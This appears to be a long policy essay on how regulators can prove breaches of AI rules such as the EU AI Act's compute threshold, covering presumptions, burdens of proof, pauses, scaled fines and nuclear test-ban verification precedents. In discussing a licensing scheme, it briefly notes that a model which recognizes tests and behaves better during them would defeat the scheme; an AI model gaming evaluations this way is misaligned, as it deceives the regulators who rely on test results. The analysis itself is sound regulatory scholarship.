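The AI Act's best-known presumption is that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the model keeps its classification. The arguments must be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

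The Commission must establish that a model passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not have to prove that the particular model is dangerous, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the model is in fact harmless, its developer takes on unnecessary duties but is not found to have broken the law.

A legislature could also have courts presume that chips ran at 40% utilization unless the developer shows otherwise. The 5,000 chips would then count as having performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and a developer could rebut the presumption with logs showing 23%. If every utilization between 20% and 60% were equally likely, 22% of developers with the same chip records would be compliant and would need their logs to prove it. The presumption is therefore fair only if, before training began, the law required developers to keep those logs.

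### The new rules on product liability

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines disclosure duties with presumptions. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It concerns compensation for people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data, so it does not help a regulator impose fines.

A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. But a claimant who makes a plausible case can get a court order requiring the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

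The court also presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is "likely" but technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove after disclosure. This presumption should matter most in countries such as Germany, where civil courts normally require more than a bare probability. It may add little in Ireland, where proving that something is more likely than not is already enough. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

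EU judges had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes *Boston Scientific* (2015), in which the Court of Justice allowed a heart device to count as defective, without proof that the particular device was faulty, because its product group had an unusually high failure rate. Unlike the market share in the blue bus case, the failure rate concerned the maker's own product. The dispute was about who should pay to replace the device.

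The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents involving AI agents. But lawmakers disagree about reviving them, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Making developers bet on their own models

Two proposals from 2026 would leave the statistical proof to the developer. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), a developer pays an entry fee, C, and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence determines how much the developer may earn, from nothing up to a cap, R, depending on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. The menu must be designed so that a developer whose model breaks the rule cannot expect to recover its fee with any licence, while every compliant developer can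 expect to earn more than the fee with at least one.

With a simple pass-or-fail test, violators stay away if their chance of passing is no higher than C/R, the fee divided by the value of passing. If the fee is €15 million and that value is capped at €100 million, the test may pass at most 15% of violators. If the market is worth €10 billion, the same fee deters violators only if the test passes no more than 0.15% of them.

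Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists exactly when the patterns of test results that count as violations form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any mixture of two violations is also a violation. Convexity is needed because a mixture's expected payout is the average of the two payouts, so if neither of two bad models can recover the fee, a developer that switches between them at random can't either. A ban on large gaps between approval rates for men and women would fail this condition, because alternating between a model that favors men and one that favors women can produce equal rates.

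In a more practical version, the developer bets on each test result. Suppose more than 90% of a model's answers must be safe. The licence starts at the value of the fee, and the developer chooses a bet that multiplies it by 1.1 after each safe answer and by 0.1 after each unsafe one. If exactly 90% of answers are safe, the licence keeps its value on average, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If fewer are safe, it loses value on average. One of the paper's experiments set the fee at 15 and the cap at 250. With the bet above, a model that answers safely 99% of the time would typically raise the licence from 15 to 250 after about 40 prompts. In the experiment, the licence for an image classifier trained not to rely on misleading backgrounds reached the cap, while the licence for an ordinary classifier never recovered the fee.

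The proof assumes that developers know how their models will perform, that the regulator controls their revenue and that test results reflect real use. A model that recognizes tests and behaves better in them defeats the scheme. The scheme also cannot enforce a compute limit or a ban on particular data, because the regulator sees only the model's outputs. And it can be harsh on compliant developers. A compliant developer with a 20% chance of passing would earn €20 million on average for its €15 million fee, but would lose the fee four times out of five.

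### Making developers prove a bound

In *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer must then show that an upper bound on its system's failure rate is within that limit. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer gets no certificate.

The method makes many small changes to each test input and records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to those figures to estimate the chance of an error, averages the result over many inputs and adds a safety margin. The main example, an automatic braking system, uses aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. It is a proof of concept, and nobody has certified a real vehicle this way.

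The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for 99% confidence requires

number of inputs = ln(100) / (2 × margin²)

A margin of 1% requires about 23,000 inputs, while one in a billion would require more than 10¹⁸, which is impractical. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and might lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. They also report that the normal curve often fails to fit language models when the changes are typing errors, in which case the method cannot formally certify the model.

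If developers carry the burden of proof, a good developer may be unable to prove that its model complies, as a simpler test shows. If a model passes 459 random tests without a failure, the regulator can be 99% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would pass all 459 only 10% of the time. With 3,000 tests and up to 17 failures allowed, it would pass about 75% of the time. A developer can therefore improve a good model's chance of passing by running more tests, which is easier for a large company.

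The same approach suits compute limits better. With the guard band worked out earlier, a developer that has to prove compliance needs an estimate under 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its records are accurate to within 30% instead of a factor of two, the estimate can be as high as 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would have a reason to keep good records even without the threat of a fine, because they would let it train with about 40% more compute.

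### The presumption of innocence

European human rights law permits presumptions against an accused person, within limits. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel of food and left with a locked trunk containing 10 kg of cannabis. Two days later, a parcel of food addressed to him arrived in Brussels. A French court acquitted him of importing drugs because there was doubt about what he knew. It still upheld a fine of 100,000 francs for smuggling, because customs law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was liable.

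The human rights court found no violation. It said states must keep such presumptions within "reasonable limits" that reflect what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. Salabiaku could have escaped liability by proving that he could not have known what was in the trunk or avoided the offence. The French judges had also weighed the evidence, including an airline official's warning not to take the trunk unless he was sure it was his. The court again found no breach of the presumption of innocence in *Pham Hoang v France* (1992).

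A presumption of 40% utilization would probably be acceptable under *Salabiaku* if developers could rebut it with ordinary logs. Treating a missing log as conclusive proof of an oversized run probably would not be acceptable, because the developer would have no defence. Lawmakers can also choose a milder burden, which British lawyers call an evidential burden. The developer would only have to produce some evidence of low utilization, and the regulator would then have to disprove it.

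### Self-incrimination and trade secrets

The right not to incriminate oneself gives companies less protection than people. In *Funke v. France* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after France penalized a man for not handing over bank records that customs officers only believed to exist. Under EU competition law, by contrast, a company must supply documents and answer factual questions, though the Commission cannot force it to admit an infringement (*Orkem*, 1989). If the courts apply the same rule to AI, the Commission could make a developer say how many chips it ran in March, but not whether it deliberately broke the law. American companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege and must hand over even incriminating records.

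Trade secrets are seldom a good reason to withhold a record from the regulator, though they can justify limiting who else sees it. Under its procedural regulation, the European Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of secrecy, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to do so.

### Costs and innocent losses

Record-keeping duties cost small developers proportionately more. If compliance costs €2 million a year, that is 0.01% of turnover for a developer with €20 billion but 4% for one with €50 million. Limiting the strictest duties to runs above a tenth of the compute limit would spare most small developers. The developers still covered could afford the storage. A full checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters is about 5 terabytes, so storing 1,000 of them would cost roughly $100,000 a month, assuming a monthly price of $20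 per terabyte.

Some records will still disappear through faulty disks, bankrupt suppliers or routine deletion. American federal courts distinguish these losses from deliberate destruction. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. For careless losses, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm to the other side's case.

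An AI regulator could follow the same rule and first look for the missing facts elsewhere, for example in the data centre owner's electricity bills. It could also require developers to report lost records within days. A developer that reports a failed disk the week it happens is much easier to believe than one that mentions it only after the regulator asks for the logs.

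## Matching the response to the strength of the evidence

Even when the law requires good records, a regulator will often have evidence that is too weak to justify a fine but too strong to ignore. An employee may report something that nobody can confirm, or a test may give a worrying result that could have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues call these ambiguous findings. A regulator that could only impose fines would have to either fine developers on weak evidence or do nothing.

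### Six responses and the proof they need

Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then escalating to a focused investigation, more intrusive verification, a precautionary pause and finally partial penalties. Their proposal is for agreements between states, but a similar order suits a regulator that deals with companies. The table ends with a full fine and removal from the market instead of partial penalties. Its percentages are rough suggestions based on the error-cost rule, which requires more proof when a mistaken response would do more harm.

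| Response | Cost to a compliant developer | Proof it should need | What the EU rules for general-purpose models require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A few days of staff time | A reason to ask | A need to check compliance |
| Focused investigation | Weeks of work | A specific anomaly and perhaps a 5% probability of a violation | No stated level of suspicion |
| Intrusive inspection | Outsiders see trade secrets | Perhaps a 25% probability, after milder steps have failed | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate |
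| Temporary pause | Lost time and sales | From about 5% to over 50%, depending on its length and the danger | A prima facie finding and an urgent risk of serious damage |
| Fine | Money and reputation | The full legal standard | A finding of a breach, with intent or negligence |
| Removal from the market | The whole product | The full standard for the breach, plus strong evidence of danger | That removal is "necessary and appropriate" |

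The Commission can request information from a provider without accusing it of wrongdoing. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, the Commission must state the purpose of the request and what information it wants, and the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider before the request is sent. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", although they were less simple than the title suggests.

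In a focused investigation, the regulator applies its ordinary methods more intensively to the suspicious area. If 1% of a run's training segments are false, a routine check of 30 random segments has a 26% chance of finding at least one, while a focused check of 300 has a 95% chance. Baker and colleagues add that the burden of such an investigation gives developers a reason to avoid causing anomalies through carelessness.

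More intrusive inspection reveals more of the developer's secrets. A compliance test might normally show the regulator only whether the developer passed. If doubts remain, Baker and colleagues would have the test release more detail, then allow more people to check the developer's declarations, starting with the developer's own staff, and finally let inspectors read the code. Inspectors can't unlearn trade secrets, so letting them read the code should require more suspicion than asking the developer a question, even though it is not a punishment.

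The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the EU's AI Act published on EUR-Lex, sets out more detailed powers over some AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. The AI Office can open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The AI Office can also order a company to keep all relevant data. Such an order should come early, because it burdens an honest developer very little and makes it unlawful for a dishonest one to delete evidence. The rules for general-purpose models contain no express power of this kind.

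Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk. Oddly, the Act states no such condition for the more severe steps of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which only have to be necessary and appropriate. According to Cornelißen, a Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that it would use these powers "in extreme cases and where necessary". A court would probably demand strong evidence anyway, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

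### Why a pause can rest on weaker proof

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights, which nobody can take back afterwards. A two-week delay would cost the developer €14 million. If the developer has broken the rules, letting it publish would do an expected €200 million of harm. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above

14 / (14 + 200) = 7%

Permanently banning the model would cost a compliant developer €2 billion, which raises the threshold to 2,000 / 2,200, or 91%. The pause needs much less proof, even though the danger and the evidence are the same, because the regulator can lift it if it turns out to be wrong.

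This reasoning assumes that the regulator will learn something during the two-week pause. If it expects to learn nothing, it will face the same choice again at the end, and the pause will become long.

EU competition law has accepted weaker proof for temporary orders, called interim measures, for decades. In *La Cinq v Commission* (1992), the court held that the Commission needs less certainty for such an order than for a final decision, and may not refuse to act merely because a first look at the facts reveals no "clear and flagrant" infringement. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice said that the interim measures it orders itself must be urgent and must not prejudge the final decision.

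The Commission has rarely imposed interim measures. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* attributes this partly to the number of conditions, since the Commission must show a prima facie infringement, urgency and a fair balance of interests. It needs less proof of the breach than it would for a final decision, but it also has to prove that waiting would be dangerous.

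In October 2025, Meta banned rival AI assistants from the WhatsApp service that businesses use to reach customers, and it later let them back in for a fee. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says that this conduct "at first sight" breaks competition law and could do irreparable harm to a growing market. In June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, reports that the company appealed in August.

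Courts can suspend such orders quickly. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* describes a 2001 Commission order against the data company IMS Health. The court suspended it within a few months because the Commission's legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable.

The Meta order came six months after the investigation opened, which would be too slow to stop an 80-day training run. Interim measures under the AI Act could be faster. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, they come before formal proceedings open, and they require a risk of serious damage, with no explicit requirement that the damage be irreparable. The only measure listed in the regulation is keeping a model off the market. It is less clear whether the Commission could also halt a training run.

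A pause has a practical limit too. It can stop a violation only on the chips that the regulator knows about.

### When a pause becomes a penalty

The order against Meta can last until June 2029 unless the investigation ends sooner (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). If the Commission then cleared Meta, the company would have served its rivals free of charge for up to three years. It would probably not recover the lost fees, because EU institutions pay damages only for sufficiently serious breaches of the law.

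A pause can cost an AI developer more than a fine. If a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion earns half of it from one model, keeping that model off the market costs about €27 million a day in lost sales. After 22 days, the loss matches the €600 million maximum fine under the AI Act, although the Commission has shown only a prima facie breach.

Stopping a training run is usually cheaper. If chips rent for $2 an hour, leaving 5,000 of them idle costs $240,000 a day, though the developer may also fall behind its competitors. A regulator should choose the cheapest pause that removes the danger.

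A longer pause should require stronger proof. In the example of the model weights, a delay cost €1 million a day and publication risked €200 million of harm, so the threshold is 7% for a two-week delay, 31% for 90 days and 65% for a year. A pause that was justified at first can therefore become unjustified as it continues, even if the evidence stays the same.

A pause also works as a penalty if it continues after the danger has passed or the regulator has stopped investigating. The European Court of Human Rights looks at a measure's purpose and severity as well as its label, so calling a pause temporary would not settle whether it is a penalty. A company also cannot always rely on an appeal, because an interim order could have its whole effect before judges reach a final decision, as the EU court recognised in *Langnese-Iglo and Scholler Lebensmittel v Commission* (1992).

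The AI Act's procedural regulation sets no time limit for interim measures. The Commission could put an expiry date in each order and renew the order only on stronger evidence. A legislature could also compensate developers who turn out to be innocent, which would discourage regulators from ordering pauses carelessly.

### Fines scaled to the probability of guilt

Under an ordinary standard of proof, a small difference in evidence can change the penalty from nothing to the full fine. If the fine is €100 million and the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, a developer with a 49% chance of guilt pays nothing, while one with a 51% chance pays the full amount. If the fine were scaled to the probability of guilt, they would pay €49 million and €51 million.

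Scaled fines also penalize developers who break the rules often but never clearly. Suppose a developer gains €30 million from each of ten violations, and the evidence for each gives only a 40% probability that it occurred. Under a preponderance standard, the developer would keep its €300 million gain. Scaled fines would cost it €400 million. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for this reason, because a series of ambiguous violations could add up to a significant one. They would also consider imposing the full penalty at random, which has the same average cost but treats developers very differently even when the evidence against them is equally strong.

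The main objection to scaling fines by the probability of a violation is that innocent developers would regularly pay them. In the first worked example, the test flagged 258 of 10,000 runs, and each flagged run had a 62% probability of being a violation. If the full fine were €100 million, developers would pay €62 million for each of the 98 innocent flagged runs, or about €6 billion in total. A run that passed would have a 0.4% probability of being a violation, so under strict scaling developers would also pay about €0.4 million for each of the 9,742 runs that passed. Setting a minimum probability for fines would prevent these smaller charges but bring back the sudden jump in penalties that scaling was meant to remove.

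Scaled fines also depend on what other developers do. The same test result would cost a developer €62 million if 2% of runs broke the rule and €90 million if 10% did.

Scaling the fine to the probability of a violation also does not reduce the average error. Suppose that probability is 60% and the full fine is €100 million. Imposing the full fine has a 40% chance of penalizing an innocent developer, so the average error is €40 million. A scaled fine of €60 million makes the largest possible error smaller, but it is wrong in every case. It takes €60 million too much from an innocent developer or €40 million too little from a guilty one, for an average error of €48 million.

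Whether scaled fines strengthen or weaken deterrence depends on what they replace. In the first worked example, scaled fines would make breaking the rule €49 million more expensive, on average, than complying. Fining every flagged developer in full would raise that difference to €79 million. But if the standard of proof were too high for a flag to justify any fine, the test alone would deter nobody, so scaled fines would deter more.

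Scaled fines would also give regulators less reason to keep investigating. At a probability of 43%, an agency could stop and collect €43 million. More evidence could raise or lower the probability, but its expected value would still be 43%, so the agency would spend money on investigating without collecting more on average. Under a high standard of proof, it would collect nothing until it found stronger evidence.

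Present EU rules don't allow fines scaled to the strength of the evidence, because the Commission must find a breach before it fines a company, and any remaining doubt favors the company. Settlements can have a similar effect to scaled fines, since a company with a 43% chance of losing may agree to pay part of the fine. Article 93 of the AI Act offers a better compromise for uncertain cases. A provider can promise measures to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case without deciding whether the provider broke the law.

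Regulators can deter repeated ambiguous violations by scaling inspections, instead of fines, to the strength of the evidence. Suppose each ambiguous finding brings a 30% chance of an intrusive inspection, which proves a real violation 95% of the time. A developer that commits ten such violations then has a 96.5% chance that the regulator proves at least one of them. An innocent developer would face some inspections but would seldom pay a fine.

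### A declaration of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A provider declares that it used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, below a notification threshold of 10²⁵. The regulator estimates 1.6 × 10²⁵ from chip records. As in the guard band calculation, 95% of estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of the error, σ, is 0.354. Earlier audits suggest that in one in ten comparable declarations, the true figure is about 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the prior odds of that figure against the declared one are 1 to 9.

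The regulator first asks how often a run exactly at the threshold would produce such a high estimate:

ln(1.6) / 0.354 = 1.33 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 9%

That does not mean the provider is 91% likely to be guilty. To find the probability of a violation, the regulator compares how well each of the two possible figures explains the estimate. The estimate matches the higher figure exactly and is twice the declared one, so the likelihood ratio is

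e^((ln 2)² / (2 × 0.354²)) = 6.8

The posterior odds are 6.8 to 9, a probability of 43%. The declaration is still more likely to be true than false.

At this stage the regulator can ask for the chip logs and look more closely at this run. It could also delay the model's release for two weeks if releasing it would be dangerous and irreversible. It cannot fine the provider, because 43% is below every standard of proof that applies to fines.

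The 43% also somewhat favors the regulator, which chose 1.6 × 10²⁵ as the guilty figure because that was its estimate. No other figure would fit the estimate as well. If the guilty figure were 1.2 × 10²⁵, the probability would be 35%. An honest provider might also have made a small mistake. If its true figure were 10²⁵, exactly at the threshold, the probability of a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ would be only 21%.

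Next, the regulator makes a second estimate, 1.7 × 10²⁵, from the size of the model and its training data. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the second has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. The probability of a violation rises to 88%, and the p-value for the two estimates together falls to 2.3%.

The errors might not be independent, because both estimates could rely on the same mistaken account of which work belonged to the run. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.307 instead of 0.250. The p-value is then 5.1%, just too high for a finding at the 5% level, and the probability of a violation is 64%. The regulator should use this lower probability unless it has tested both methods on runs of known size and found that their errors are unrelated.

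The next table shows how much the result depends on the prior. The last column assumes that the provider also refuses to hand over its logs, and that violators are six times as likely to refuse as compliant developers.

| Prior probability of a violation | One estimate | Two estimates, correlation 0.5 | Two independent estimates | Two estimates, correlation 0.5, and a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
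| 2% | 12% | 25% | 57% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% | 64% | 88% | 91% |
| 20% | 63% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| 50% | 87% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

A prior of 50% might be reasonable if a credible employee had already reported a hidden stage of training. At a prior of 2%, the provider is probably innocent even given two correlated estimates.

With a 10% prior and two estimates, the regulator has good grounds to inspect the data centre and re-run parts of the training. An American or British court could find a violation more likely than not, at a probability of 64% or 88%, but only if the judges and jurors accepted the prior, which a good defence lawyer would attack. An EU court would probably not reach a firm conviction, since even 88% leaves a one in eight chance that the declaration was true.

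If the provider hands over its logs, they should settle the matter. The logs might, for example, allow an estimate that is within 30% of the truth 95% of the time. If that estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, the probability of a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ falls well below 1%, and the regulator should end any pause and close the case. If it is 1.5 × 10²⁵, the regulator can make a finding, because a run at the threshold would produce an estimate that high only about once in 800 cases.

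In the EU, the breach would be the failure to notify the Commission, and a fine would also require intent or negligence. A provider that declared little more than half of its actual compute would struggle to show that it had been careful. Removing the model from the market would need separate evidence that the model is dangerous, which a large training run does not prove. The provider could notify the Commission late, carry out the evaluations and continue to sell the model.

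If the logs are missing, the regulator has to find out why. A refusal to provide them raises the probability of a violation from 64% to 91% on the table's assumptions, but only to 73% if violators are one and a half times as likely to refuse as compliant providers. The regulator can fine a provider for withholding records without guessing how much more likely violators are to refuse, but only if the provider has the records or had a duty to keep them. The AI Act does not expressly require chip logs.

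If a disk failed and the provider reported it promptly, the probability stays at about 64%. The regulator can then check the data centre's electricity records and re-run part of the training.

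## Accusing a state of breaking an AI agreement

A regulator that doubts a company's declaration can demand its logs, inspect its data centre and defend a fine in court. When the declaration comes from another government, each of these steps usually requires that government's consent. The same problem arises when a developer's home government shields it. The best evidence may come from spies whose identities must stay secret, and the body that judges it may consist of governments with interests of their own.

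The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, which they can do in advance by treaty. The Gambia could sue Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya minority because both had joined the Genocide Convention, which lets members take disputes to the Court. An AI agreement could include a similar clause, but a powerful state might ignore a judgment against it. When the Court ruled against the United States in 1986 for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, the US vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

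### What international courts require

In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its territory neither proved that Albania knew about the mines nor shifted the burden of proof. But that control also made direct evidence hard to get, so Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had watched the channel closely, and experts who visited the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships. It rejected the graver charge that Albania had arranged for Yugoslavia to lay the mines.

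An AI agreement could use the same distinction. It is much easier to prove that a government failed to stop or report a forbidden training run on its territory than to prove that it ordered the run. If the agreement makes governments responsible for supervising their developers, an accuser doesn't have to show that a company acted on official instructions.

The International Court of Justice's strictest wording on proof appears in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), which required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide. The Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that it had committed it. Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's records as military secrets, and the Court declined to order it to produce full copies.

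*From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, May 2026) argued that the Court's "fully conclusive" standard made findings of genocide rare by design, because the Court also required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from circumstantial evidence. That November, the Court held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time (AFP, *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya*, 2026). It kept the "fully conclusive" standard, which the lawyer Marko Milanovic considers the same in practice as proof beyond reasonable doubt (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

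The judges split nine to six, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), an unofficial guide to the judgment. The dissenters thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain what Myanmar's forces did. Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the judges agreed that a state can have other aims as well as genocide, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Judges who have seen the same evidence can therefore disagree even under a very high standard of proof.

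The Court also considered how sure earlier investigators had to be of their findings. Milanovic reports that the Court was somewhat cautious about a UN mission that had needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings, though it thought the mission's methods were rigorous. It gave considerable weight to a second UN body, which had collected evidence to the criminal standard. AI inspectors who expect a dispute to reach a court should therefore gather stronger evidence than they need to open an inquiry.

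A breach of a compute cap is far less grave than genocide, so "fully conclusive" proof may not be necessary. The Court has never fixed one standard for ordinary disputes. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that the Court's various phrases may be different wordings of three familiar standards. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the US blamed Iran for a mine that damaged an American warship, and pointed out that other mines from the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and the US lost on that point.

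### The 150-kiloton dispute

The closest precedent for a dispute over a compute cap is one over a limit on the size of nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries began observing it in 1976, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990.

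American analysts estimated Soviet yields from abroad. They averaged the strength of the seismic waves at many stations to get a magnitude, *M*, and used a formula to find the yield, *q*:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the constants A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The US kept its values secret, so outsiders could not fully check its estimates.

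The formula needed a correction because the test sites had different geology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet test there therefore looked larger than a Nevada test of the same yield. The problem had appeared by 1965, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

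When the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit, the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977, the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If Kazakhstan had needed the same correction as Alaska, a factor of 3.75, applying half of it would have left an error of √3.75, or about 1.9, because the formula uses logarithms. A lawful test of 150 kilotons would have looked like one of 290 kilotons.

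From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that the claims of cheating were wrong and that analysts had not properly allowed for the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. The Office also calculated that if a country carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and 95% of estimates were within a factor of two of the truth, there would be a 92% chance of at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more.

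American officials made two further errors of reasoning. Defence officials told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and that the chance of three such tests all measuring that low was about 1 in 64,000. This calculation assumes that the measurement errors are random. If a state knew that its rival always underestimated its tests, it could exploit the bias, but in this dispute the bias made Soviet tests look too large.

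The second error was to reverse the burden of proof. In 1988, the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that the US wanted to verify Soviet compliance "beyond reasonable doubt" and could not yet do so. He gave this as the reason for calling Soviet violations likely. He was requiring the Soviet Union to prove its innocence to the criminal standard, and treating poor measurement as evidence of guilt. The 1990 report to Congress dropped the word "likely" and mentioned only what "past evidence suggested".

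Van der Vink and Paine think the administration exaggerated the uncertainty to avoid a complete ban on testing. They were not neutral. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their account is not independent of it. But Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also concluded in 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

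### How better measurement narrowed the range

The Office of Technology Assessment expressed the accuracy of yield estimates as a factor of uncertainty. A factor of 2 means that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95% of cases. The last two columns of the table apply the guard band calculation used for compute estimates to a test of exactly 150 kilotons.

| Method | Factor of uncertainty | Range of 95% of estimates (kilotons) | Line for a 5% risk of false accusation | Line for a 1% risk |
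|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard seismic method | 2 | 75–300 | 268 | 341 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave | 1.5 | 100–225 | 211 | 243 |
| Seismic method at a calibrated site, or on-site cable | 1.3 | 115–195 | 187 | 205 |

Combining different kinds of seismic wave reduces random error. Three independent methods, each with a factor of 2, have a combined factor of about 1.5. To remove the bias, the two countries had to calibrate the test site by measuring explosions there whose yield they already knew.

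The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. The speed of the crushing indicated the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could be equally accurate at a calibrated site. CORRTEX also needed the host's cooperation and could not detect secret tests.

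In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the 150-kiloton limit. American officials said the true yield was clearly below 150. They were probably right, since readings that high are quite normal for a lawful test near the limit, but they had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

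The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that an estimate of 180 to 190 kilotons would be enough to conclude that a violation was likely. For the most accurate methods, that is close to the threshold that gives a country testing at the limit a 5% chance of being falsely accused. For methods with a factor of 2 uncertainty, it is far below the corresponding threshold of 268 kilotons. The 5% chance applies to each test, so a country that ran 20 tests at the limit would have a 64% chance of being falsely accused at least once.

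The two countries had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. A compute agreement could copy this rule, because developers can't always predict exactly how much compute a run will need. The Office of Technology Assessment admitted that a cheat could use such an allowance to excuse an occasional small violation. The compute limit should therefore be set somewhat below the level at which a run becomes dangerous.

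### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency decides in advance how much missing nuclear material it must be able to detect. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, the agency typically aims for a 90% probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with a false alarm rate of 5% or less.

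Inspectors add up what entered a plant, subtract what left it and compare the result with what remains. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured difference. A 5% false alarm rate puts the alarm at 1.645σ. A real loss must exceed that by another 1.282σ to set off the alarm 90% of the time, so

detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.282) × σ = 2.93σ

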